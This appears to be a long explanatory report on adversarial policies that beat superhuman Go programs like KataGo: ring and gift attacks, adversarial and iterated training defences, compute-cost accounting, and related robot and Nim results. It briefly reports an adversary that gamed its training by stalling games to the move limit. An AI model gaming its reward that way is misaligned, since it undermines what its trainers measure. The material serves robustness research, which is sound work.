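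Tseng and colleagues concluded that adding a few layers to the 16-layer transformer would probably not help. If it had too few layers to analyse a large ring, even with attention, it should do better on small boards, where there is less to analyse. They found that it was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, and they constructed a position on an 11×11 board that it misjudged with 512 visits. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

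The transformer was also trained much less than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the attacked KataGo network had about 38 times as much training, so a transformer with comparable training might judge rings better. The results so far give little reason to expect this, because the transformer's weakness showed no sign of shrinking as it trained, and much longer training did not remove the weakness in KataGo.

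### Hybrid networks and KataGo's new transformers

Some evidence suggests that architecture affects how severe the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced ResTNet, a hybrid network that repeats two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block. The hybrid lowered the average probability of being attacked by the cyclic adversary from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also raised the accuracy of ladder predictions from 59.15% to 80.01%. Both results fit the idea that attention helps a network combine information from distant parts of the board.

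The hybrid, ResTNet, still evaluated rings poorly, although its mean squared error on circular patterns fell from 2.58 to 1.07. If these figures use AlphaZero's usual scale, on which a loss is −1 and a win is +1, a network that rated every position as even would have an error of 1. ResTNet's evaluations of rings would then have improved from confidently wrong to no better than rating every position as even. That would still help in a game, because a program is more likely to defend a ring it rates as doubtful than one it rates as safe.

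Tseng and colleagues likewise describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. They add that it learned from games by people and convolutional programs, not from self-play, and that its developers did not validate its playing strength. The study also leaves attacks other than the cyclic adversary to future work, so ResTNet's lower figure does not show how well it would resist an adversary trained against it.

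KataGo has since changed architecture. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support transformer networks. In KataGo's update log, the developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August. On 15 September the developers wrote that training was going well, but that the new networks were probably not yet as strong as they should be because of training problems.

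Rings don't appear in the update log, and no known published test had tried the new transformers on cyclic positions as of early October 2026. Such a test would be valuable because these networks are far stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained. If the cyclic attack still worked, it would be harder to blame the earlier result on a weak or undertrained network. It would be harder to interpret a result in which the new networks resisted the attack, because KataGo's main run had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022.

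## Adding circular positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that some self-play games started from positions with a large ring already on the board. Within five months, the original cyclic adversary had almost stopped winning. Adversaries that trained further against the new networks still beat them, mostly by capturing rings of a slightly different kind.

### Three criteria for a robust program

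A program that wins every game against one attack can still lose to another, so Tseng and colleagues judge a defence by three criteria that do not depend on any particular attack.

A program is *human-robust* if it makes no losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In a hypothetical test, an observer who knows how the game will go can hand some of the program's decisions to an amateur who doesn't. The program fails if the amateur consistently and intentionally turns losses into wins. Lucky guesses and unnecessary moves that happen to save a group don't count.

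*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program $\pi$ it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_T\{\text{cost}(T): T\text{ yields an adversary that wins at least }1-p\text{ of games against }\pi\}$$

Here $T$ is any way of training an adversary, and the adversary may not use more computation per move than $\pi$ does. Nobody can try every $T$, so a successful attack shows only that the true figure is no higher than the compute that attack used. Tseng and colleagues usually report this compute as a share of the program's training compute. For an adversary that needs to win only half its games, the share can't exceed 100%, because an attacker could repeat the program's training and get an equal opponent.

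*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also have the program play a copy of itself whose amount of search stays fixed. If the program needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, extra search does not correct this weakness well.

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an opponent has few ways to interfere, and beginners can easily learn to defend a ring.

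### How the defence works

*Positional adversarial training* changes only the starting positions of some self-play games. Wu selected positions from the cyclic adversary's games and spent several hours adding variants by hand, such as the same ring with more or fewer liberties. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions. As players online found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo's training already used this technique for other problems. In 2023, about 14% of its self-play games started from specially chosen positions, including those from the Flying Dagger opening.

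KataGo plays both sides from the added positions, so it never plays against the adversary. Because the fight over the circular group has already started, each game soon provides evidence about which side should win that fight. Tseng and colleagues note that this takes fewer games than playing a trained adversary from an empty board, but someone who understands the attack has to choose the positions.

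Wu did not know whether such a small share would be enough. In the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, another participant relayed the idea that rings are more common in toroidal Go, where opposite edges of the board are joined, and asked whether KataGo should train on that too. The small share was enough to change how the network evaluated many rings, but after two months Wu wrote, in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that the network was still learning and that some tactical cases seemed harder than others.

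By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Even without search, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research website. The adversary had won every game against the undefended 2022 network when that network played without search.

KataGo needed fairly little data to learn to judge the rings in this attack. Its training run produced about 266 million positions between the last undefended network and the one from May 2023. If games with rings yielded as many training positions as other games, then at 0.08% of games they supplied about 213,000 positions, and the true number was higher because the share rose. The network could learn to judge at least these rings, which counts against the idea that its architecture could not represent the right answer.

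### Adversaries that trained again

Beating a fixed adversary is a weak test, because a real attacker can adapt. Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. At 100,000 visits it won 7 games out of 40, which is consistent with a true win rate between about 7% and 33%.

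Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, repeatedly replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network. The resulting *continuous adversary* beat the December 2023 network, which had received more than three times as much training on circular positions as the May network.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from the gift attack, a different kind of exploit described below. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further, against the newest network, for only 293 GPU-days. This produced the *big adversary*, which builds larger, oblong rings.

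| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% | 9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| May 2023 | Retrained original | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
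| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% | 11% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% | 4% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares in the last column include the compute used for the earlier adversaries from which training started. The big adversary's extra training took only 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

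These networks clearly fail the first criterion. An amateur could save the ring by capturing the group inside it. A successful attack also did not require very much compute. An adversary trained with 9% as much compute as the May 2024 network won more than half of its games at 65,536 visits. More search helped KataGo, but 16 times as much reduced the big adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

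The defence still helped. No later adversary matched the original's 97% win rate, and the continuous adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring, which may mean that few other shapes still worked. *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary for general readers, describes the December 2023 network as harder to attack but incompletely defended. Wang and colleagues also found that adversaries' win rates rose more slowly with training than against the undefended network. They roughly estimated that their retrained adversary would need 10,000 GPU-days of training to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

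The big adversary's rapid progress makes it doubtful that attacks kept needing more compute to train. It also won 35% of games against the *December* network at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network, while the continuous adversary won 27%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous adversary had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was difficult to improve. If so, it needed more compute because its training was inefficient, and the extra compute is little evidence of how strong the defence was.

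### The gift attack

The gift attack does not involve a ring. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings, hoping that it would explore other strategies. They trained it against the December 2023 network for another 1,697 GPU-days.

For part of that time it learned to stall by dragging games out with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. More than half of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues first counted such games as losses, then penalized them more than any normal loss, after which the stalling stopped.

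The finished adversary leads KataGo to give away two stones in a shape that Go players call "sending two, returning one". In a simplified version with three neighbouring points in a row, KataGo has a stone on point 2, and points 1 and 3 are empty. The adversary's stones occupy all the other points next to 1 and 2, and KataGo's stones occupy all the other points next to 3.

1. KataGo plays on point 1, so it now has two connected stones whose only liberty is point 3.
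2. The adversary plays on point 3 and captures both.
3. KataGo wants to play on point 2 again and capture the stone on point 3. This would leave one KataGo stone on point 2 and the other two points empty, exactly as before step 1.

Positional superko therefore forbids the recapture. The adversary can then fill point 2, which turns point 1 into an eye. If its group already has one eye elsewhere, the group is now alive. Under situational superko the recapture would be legal, because the board position would repeat but with the other player to move.

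KataGo could have avoided the problem by connecting at point 3 or by playing elsewhere. After the gift, it can sometimes recover by making a threat elsewhere on the board. If the adversary answers, the whole-board position has changed and KataGo may recapture. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few threats available.

A game on *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the research website, shows how such gifts can lose a game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, but the adversary's group had no other eye yet, so the mistake did no serious damage. The adversary made the other eye at move 263. At move 344 KataGo offered two stones again, which brought a dead group back to life. It did the same on the other side of the board at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

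The failure is surprising because KataGo had trained under superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Even without superko, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested that the adversary might be setting up a disaster too many moves ahead for the network to predict. Wu replied that the gift attack takes only two or three moves, and that both the policy head and the value head miss it. Because the attack is so short, search corrects this error more easily than it corrects errors about rings. The attack's win rate falls sharply when KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

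Wu changed the superko rule in the network's input for these positions, and its predictions stayed the same. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the result, and this shape appears fairly often in real games where the order of moves makes it harmless. Wu thinks the network therefore learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception.

The network had seen few large rings in training but many examples of the gift shape, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shape occurs in 10,000 training positions and superko changes the result in ten of them. A network that ignores superko is right in 99.9% of these positions. Training it on another 10,000 with the same proportions would do little to correct the error. It needs more positions where superko changes the result, preferably alongside harmless ones that look almost the same.

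The gift attack still exploits a gap in training coverage, because the exception it relies on is very rare in training. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network, so the network could learn the exception once it had enough examples.

Training on circular positions probably didn't create this weakness, because Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions. But the adversary won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits, so the adversary had probably learned to set up the shape against one particular opponent.

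### Attacks by hand

Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and reproduced all three attacks against the December 2023 network without a computer's help during play. His results varied a great deal:

| Attack | KataGo's visits in the game he won | Other attempts |
|---|---:|---|
| Gift | 1 | Several failures at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous | 512 | More than 20 attempts in all |
| Big | 4,096 | Two failures before the win |

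Pelrine could easily set up the gift shape, but at higher visits KataGo no longer offered the stones. For the attack to work, KataGo has to search that area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, it plays those instead. A trained adversary can apparently maintain this balance at 512 visits, but a person can't easily judge how KataGo is dividing its search.

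Pelrine had to disguise the continuous attack. In his winning game, he cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring, a valuable move that he might have played anyway and that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail, then missed its last chance to save the ring. Even with 4,096 visits, it chose the wrong move in the critical position, so the same trap might have worked against a stronger setting.

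For the big attack he built a large inner group and gave the stones around the ring many liberties, so KataGo had to detect the danger earlier. KataGo seemed to react at move 142 by making an eye for the ring, but it let him close the encirclement by move 191. At move 232 it could still have forced a seki, or local stalemate, and used the time to capture one of the surrounding groups, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

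Pelrine had won 14 of 15 even games against an undefended KataGo bot, so the extra training seems to have made the attack harder for him. The settings differed and he played few games, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But his win at 4,096 visits shows that a person, and not only a trained program, can set up positions that the defended network misplays.

### Too many kinds of ring, or too little generalisation

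Wu explains these results differently from Tseng and colleagues. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu argued that fights over rings vary enormously. The ring may be large or small, and it may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and there may be another ring inside the first. The ring may also be in a capturing race with an outside group, and either side may have kos that affect the liberty count. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 combinations.

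Self-play explores ordinary capturing races fairly well, but Wu thinks that too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings, which leaves it with many separate weaknesses. An adversary finds one or two of these in training and gains nothing by finding more. When Wu adds positions from that attack, he corrects those weaknesses but leaves many others. On this view, it doesn't mean much that one adversary usually makes large rings and another builds them at the side of the board.

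Tseng and colleagues put more weight on the network's failure to generalise. A person who has learned to watch the ring's liberties and capture the inner group in time can defend against all these attacks without studying thousands of combinations. KataGo trained on many examples of such fights and still lost to close variants.

The two explanations overlap, since Wu also says that the network generalises too little. They differ more on how much additional positions could help. If the main problem is the number of cases, a larger and more varied collection might eventually cover enough of them for the network to handle the rest, but if the network tends to learn each case separately, an attacker can keep finding cases that the collection misses.

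The results support parts of both views. The attacks' win rates fell sharply after each addition, from 65 to 3% and from 91 to 0%, so the network can learn what the collection contains. The big adversary's success after 293 GPU-days of extra training shows that this learning did not extend far enough. However, the collection was small and drew on only a few attacks. If 0.3% of self-play games began from ring positions, those games would account for about 24 of the roughly 8,000 GPU-days of training between the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, less than a tenth of the big adversary's extra training. Wu kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games, so the experiment does not show what a much larger effort would achieve.

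A better test would be to train several networks on increasing numbers of ring types and measure their errors on types that none of them had seen. If those errors fell quickly as the number of types grew, that would support Wu's explanation. If they stayed high while errors on familiar types disappeared, the networks would be learning the cases one by one. No published experiment makes this comparison. Tseng and colleagues instead trained KataGo against a series of new adversaries and devoted a much larger share of games to the attacks.

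### Networks since May 2024

The KataGo project also began releasing larger and stronger convolutional networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks, because that would have required adapting their software to a newer version of KataGo. As of early October 2026, there was no known published test of a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026.

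Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 did not test whether newer networks resist adversarial attacks, because he played ordinary Go. These networks may resist the attacks that Wu has added to their training, as earlier networks did. Finding out whether they also resist new attacks would require training an adversary against them.

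## Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu chose by hand the ring positions for KataGo's training, and each new adversary found a kind of ring that his collection had not covered well enough. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. In *iterated adversarial training*, an adversary learns a new attack, the victim learns to resist it, and the two steps repeat in the hope that no attacks will be left. After nine rounds the victim resisted every attack it had trained against, but the next adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

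### How a round works

Let $v_n$ be the victim and $a_n$ the adversary at the end of round $n$. The starting victim, $v_0$, is the undefended KataGo network from June 2022, and $a_0$ is the original cyclic adversary. Each round has two steps:

1. The victim trains further, starting from $v_{n-1}$. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and the rest against itself, and becomes $v_n$.
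2. The adversary trains further, starting from $a_{n-1}$, by playing only against a frozen copy of $v_n$. It becomes $a_n$.

The victim meets the adversary in whole games from an empty board, so nobody has to choose positions by hand.

Tseng and colleagues chose the 18% after training copies of $v_0$ on different mixtures of data. Copies often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% of the data or less. When it supplied 95% or more, they learned to beat the adversary more slowly. The researchers therefore aimed for 90%. The victim learns from both sides of a self-play game but only from its own moves against the adversary, so self-play's share of the data is

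$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82+0.18}\approx 0.90$$

The victim trained in each round until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary trained until it won most of its games at a chosen number of victim visits or used up its budget. These targets changed as attacks became harder to train:

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most victim visits the adversary trained against |
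|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Some of this training was avoidable. In round 1 the victim stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, but the researchers kept training it in the hope of a 100% win rate. In round 4 they probably wasted 420 GPU-days training the adversary against a half-trained version of the victim.

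### Every adversary against every victim

Tseng and colleagues then played all the adversaries against all the victims and arranged the win rates in a matrix, with a column for each adversary and a row for each victim. The upper left corner of the matrix typically looks like this when the victims use 16 visits:

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Adversary wins | Adversary wins | Adversary wins |
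| $v_1$ | Victim wins | Adversary wins | Adversary wins |
| $v_2$ | Victim wins | Victim wins | Adversary wins |

Entries on the diagonal show each adversary against the victim it trained to beat. Entries just below the diagonal show each victim against the adversary it trained to resist. Entries further below match newer victims with older adversaries, and entries above the diagonal match newer adversaries with older victims.

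With at least 16 visits, the victims typically kept beating all the earlier adversaries. If the two sides were cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, an old attack would eventually work again on a newer victim, and some of the entries far below the diagonal would be wins for the adversary.

One reason is that the victim's training window was large enough to hold the games from every earlier round, so the victim kept training on old attacks. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this. The adversary's window was smaller, so games from one round dropped out during the next. New adversaries still beat old victims, which suggests that an attack strong enough to beat a later victim usually works on earlier ones too. *GPT-Red*, a 2026 study of automated attacks on language models, also compares attackers with earlier and later defenders.

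The adversaries $a_5$, $a_6$ and $a_8$ did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. Those victims don't seem to have been especially robust, since $a_9$ beat every victim even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weak adversaries got stuck improving the first attack that partly worked. If so, the experiment had fewer than nine useful rounds, because the next victim in each case, including the final victim $v_9$, trained against an opponent that posed little threat.

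### What the victims learned

Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. They rarely won every game, even though the adversaries play badly apart from their attack. At 16 visits, the victims still lost a significant share of games.

Search hid some of the victim's remaining weakness. During round 9, the victim won about 97% of its training games, in which it used 300 visits, and this figure hardly changed. At eight visits, its win rate rose from 49% to 74%. The network itself was apparently still improving, though the training games no longer showed it.

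The victims also became better at resisting an attack they had not trained against. The continuous adversary was trained outside these rounds, against KataGo's defended network from December 2023. Its results got steadily worse from $v_0$ to $v_4$ and then levelled off, and it won only 5% of games against $v_9$. Although $a_9$ had not trained against the December 2023 network, it won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, so the weakness it exploits remained after two separate defences.

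The training made the victim somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, $v_9$ lost 66% of its games to $v_0$, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it is 107 Elo points weaker. Its estimated rating of 5,017 is still far above any human's. The games against adversaries may not be the only cause, because the researchers also used a single rule set and switched off several of the measures that normally broaden KataGo's self-play, to simplify the software.

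### Attacks on the final victim

An outside attacker might be able to query $v_9$ but would not normally have the eight earlier victims, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against $v_9$ alone.

| Opponent of $v_9$ | Visits used by $v_9$ | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute as a share of $v_9$'s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $a_9$ | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| $a_9$ | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
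| Atari adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The *atari adversary* started from the same early network as the gift adversary, but learned to capture rings anyway. It is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent can capture them on the next move.

This attack uses a shape called a *bamboo joint*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner plays on the other and the pairs stay connected. The atari adversary leads $v_9$ to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one of the joints. $v_9$ makes the usual connecting move, which leaves the ring with one liberty, and the adversary captures it. An amateur would see that $v_9$ should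 capture one of the surrounding stones instead.

The *stall adversary* started from the fully trained original and needed only 211 more GPU-days. It passes on its first few moves, then sets up a ring attack. When it passes as Black on an empty board, $v_9$ could pass too and win immediately because of komi, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained with it off would have found another ring attack.

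Both adversaries used 600 visits per move against the victim's 512, but their wins did not depend on this extra search. The stall adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600, and the atari adversary still won more than half of its games with 64.

Both attacks almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, and further training did not improve them. This is only weak evidence that $v_9$ is safe at that level, because $a_9$ won most of its games there after training against at most 512 visits. An adversary can also improve suddenly after a long period without progress, as the original cyclic adversary did. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the atari adversary had reached its limit or would have improved in the same way.

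### Who pays for the search

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. No victim trained against $a_9$, so leaving out the last round of adversary training gives a fairer ratio of about 15.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, even though learning to resist a known attack took about 31 GPU-days per round on average, or 0.14% of the computation used to train $v_0$. A defender who wants to block an attack before anyone uses it has to find it first, which means training both the attacker and the defence, while an attacker needs only one attack that the defender has missed.

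The 26% figure for $a_9$ depends on this accounting. The total for $v_9$ is 28,296 GPU-days, of which 21,681 went into $v_0$ and only 282 into the later victims. The remaining 6,300 (approximately) went into training the adversaries that $v_9$ and its predecessors trained against. That adversary training also makes up most of the 7,337 GPU-days counted for $a_9$. If $v_9$'s total left out the adversaries, the figure for $a_9$ would be 33%. An attacker who already had $a_8$ would need 1,005 GPU-days for the last round, less than 4% of $v_9$'s total.

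Because finding attacks is the bottleneck, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to do it. One candidate is *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a network's internal activations directly, so nobody has to find a real game that produces the failure. Another is to keep updating the victim while an adversary learns to exploit it.

### Slow progress or an endless chase

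Some idealised versions of this procedure always finish. In the *double oracle* algorithm, each player has a list of strategies. In each round, the algorithm finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists, then expands each list with that player's best response to the equilibrium. A finite game has a finite number of strategies, so eventually neither player can find a better response, and the algorithm has reached an equilibrium of the full game.

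The algorithm could still take far too long to finish. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game. For games in which both players see everything, as in Go, it is still unknown whether this can happen when the algorithm does not pick the least helpful of several equally good responses. The Go experiment is not even guaranteed to finish, because its adversaries are not exact best responses and one network has to learn all the defences.

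The defence showed some signs of progress. Old attacks did not return, and the first four rounds improved resistance to the continuous adversary. Attacks that work at high visits also came to need more training. An early version of the original adversary won 65% of games against $v_0$ at 4,096 visits after roughly 750 GPU-days of training. The only adversary known to do about as well against $v_9$ took 7,337 GPU-days, almost ten times as many. Both figures are upper limits on the training needed, since attacks that use less compute may exist. At lower visits, the defence may not have increased the training needed at all. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games against $v_9$ at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit $v_0$.

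But the adversaries could keep using rings in every round. The first put a small living group inside the ring, and the second used a very large group. The fourth to sixth surrounded territory of their own and let the victim invade it, which closed the ring around a group at the edge. The seventh and eighth built the inner group around kos, and the ninth replaced the kos with a small diamond of stones. A person can answer all of them in the same way, but the victims apparently learned a narrower defence in each round.

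Judging by the length of the training runs, the victims learned from roughly 64 million new positions, about six million of which came from games against adversaries. Many of those six million would not have contained a ring yet, but the number is still far larger than the 213,000 positions estimated earlier for KataGo's first five months of training on rings. A shortage of examples is therefore a poor explanation for $v_9$'s losses. Either the examples were too similar or the network generalises poorly from them.

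The experiment can't easily separate these two explanations because $a_1$ to $a_9$ all descend from the same adversary. Their attacks changed from round to round, but only within a limited range. A victim that trained against many adversaries with different starting points might learn a more general defence. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence on whether more varied opponents would correct a fault in self-play itself.

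Nine rounds are too few to tell whether the attacks would eventually run out. The matrix makes a simple cycle unlikely, at least while the victim keeps training on old attacks. If the procedure is converging, it is doing so slowly, because resistance to the continuous adversary stopped improving after round 4 while the compute used kept rising.

### What a scaling study would have to measure

A better way to decide the question would be to measure how the cost of a successful attack changes as the defender spends more. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this for language models that perform tasks such as recognising spam. Let $D$ be the computation spent on defence and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate. If the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, then

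$$A=k\,D^{\,s}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $s$ is the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence also doubles the cost of attack. With a slope of 0.5, a hundred times as much defence makes the attack only ten times as expensive, so the attacker gains as both sides spend more.

Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied on the spam task. But the whole line shifted in the defender's favour as models got larger, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They also tested whether models trained against harmful strings at the end of the input could resist strings placed elsewhere. Larger models resisted strings inserted shortly before the end, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

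A similar study in Go would need networks defended with several different amounts of computation, and $D$ would have to include the computation used to find the attacks they trained on. For each network, the researchers would measure how much computation a new adversary needs to win, say, half of its games. They would need to repeat this at several visit settings, because the atari and stall attacks are strong at 512 visits and almost useless at 4,096. They would also need to test networks of different sizes, include kinds of ring that the victims had never trained on, and check the networks' ordinary playing strength.

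One adversary per network would not be enough, because some training runs get stuck and others improve suddenly. The attack's settings also matter. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 versions of one attack against six defences for reinforcement-learning agents, and the best settings mostly differed from one defence to another. Researchers who reused the same attack settings throughout a study could therefore mistake a badly tuned attack for a strong defence.

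Such a study would take about 42,000 GPU-days if it trained five adversaries against each of six defended networks and each adversary needed as much compute as the atari adversary, about 1,400 GPU-days. That is slightly more than the entire training of KataGo's May 2024 network took. Smaller boards would reduce the compute, but Tseng and colleagues recommend at least 13×13, because their adversaries' characteristic attacks did not work on boards smaller than 11×11 and some needed even more space.

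## Self-play in other games and with other starting positions

KataGo, Leela Zero and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained all learned Go by self-play, so their shared weakness could come from the game or from the training. Results from other games and from modified self-play help separate the two possibilities. The modifications include starting games from unusual positions and training against a wider range of opponents.

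### An opponent that never stands up

Before anyone attacked KataGo in this way, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots in two-player games. In one game a runner tries to get past a blocker, in another a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, and in a third two robots wrestle. The victim robots had trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained against a frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

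The adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal one. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical one. With the blocker hidden, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but lost 78% against the normal blocker. This shows that the adversary won because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, not because it physically blocked the runner.

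Unfamiliar behavior alone rarely beat the victims. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the running and wrestling games, even though random opponents also produced very unusual activity in the victims' networks. Scripted random moves also did poorly against KataGo. To win in either setting, the adversary had to find the particular unfamiliar situations that its victim handled badly.

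The method worked better in some games than in others. In the wrestling game, a player loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, whose positions take fewer numbers to describe. Gleave and colleagues think an adversary has more ways to confuse a victim that observes more of it.

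Further training against the adversary partly protected the runner, as similar training later did for KataGo. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a newly trained adversary did at least as well as the first had originally. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the defence had at least forced it to use physical contact.

These victims were among the best available for their tasks, but they were not very reliable. In the penalty game, goalkeepers that moved at random or did nothing won as many as 30 to 50% of games. A victim that loses so often to such opponents may simply not have learned its task well, and a stronger one might not have such weaknesses. The attack on KataGo showed that, in Go, even a superhuman program can have them. The robot experiments show that adversarial policies can also beat networks that use neither convolutions nor tree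 search, in games that don't involve capturing stones.

### Nim and its parity rule

Researchers can find some of a program's errors by training an adversary against it, but they can't learn the total number this way. In games with a known solution, they can check each move directly.

Nim is one such game. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns look like this:

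| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last counts are odd. Removing the whole heap of nine makes all four even, and it is the only winning move.

The rule depends on *parity*, whether a number is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. A single counter can change who is winning, so a player who cannot see one of the heaps may have no idea who is ahead. In Go, part of the board usually gives some indication.

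In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion need not be an expert, because it can steer the game towards positions it knows.

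With five heaps, the value head identified the winner in about 90% of positions. With six heaps it was right in just over 60%, and with seven it did about as well as guessing, while the policy head was also close to random. The programs' Elo ratings still rose during training, though the seven-heap program's eventually levelled off. Zhou and Riis take the rising ratings as a sign that the programs were becoming champions.

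But those ratings came from games against earlier versions of the same program, and a champion must be competitive against any opponent. KataGo has a superhuman rating but loses to the cyclic adversary in games that start from an empty board, so it is not a champion by this definition either.

The five-heap program had a similar weakness. In the starting position, its policy head gave 97.9% to the winning move, 1.9% to one losing move and 0.2% to all other moves combined. One of those other moves removes two counters from the heap of seven. If an opponent makes this mistake, the program can win by taking seven counters from the heap of nine, but its policy head gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. In more than four million search steps, the program tried the winning reply only about nine times. Its value head correctly rated the position after that losing move as bad, so the error was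 in the policy head, whereas KataGo's value head also misjudges rings.

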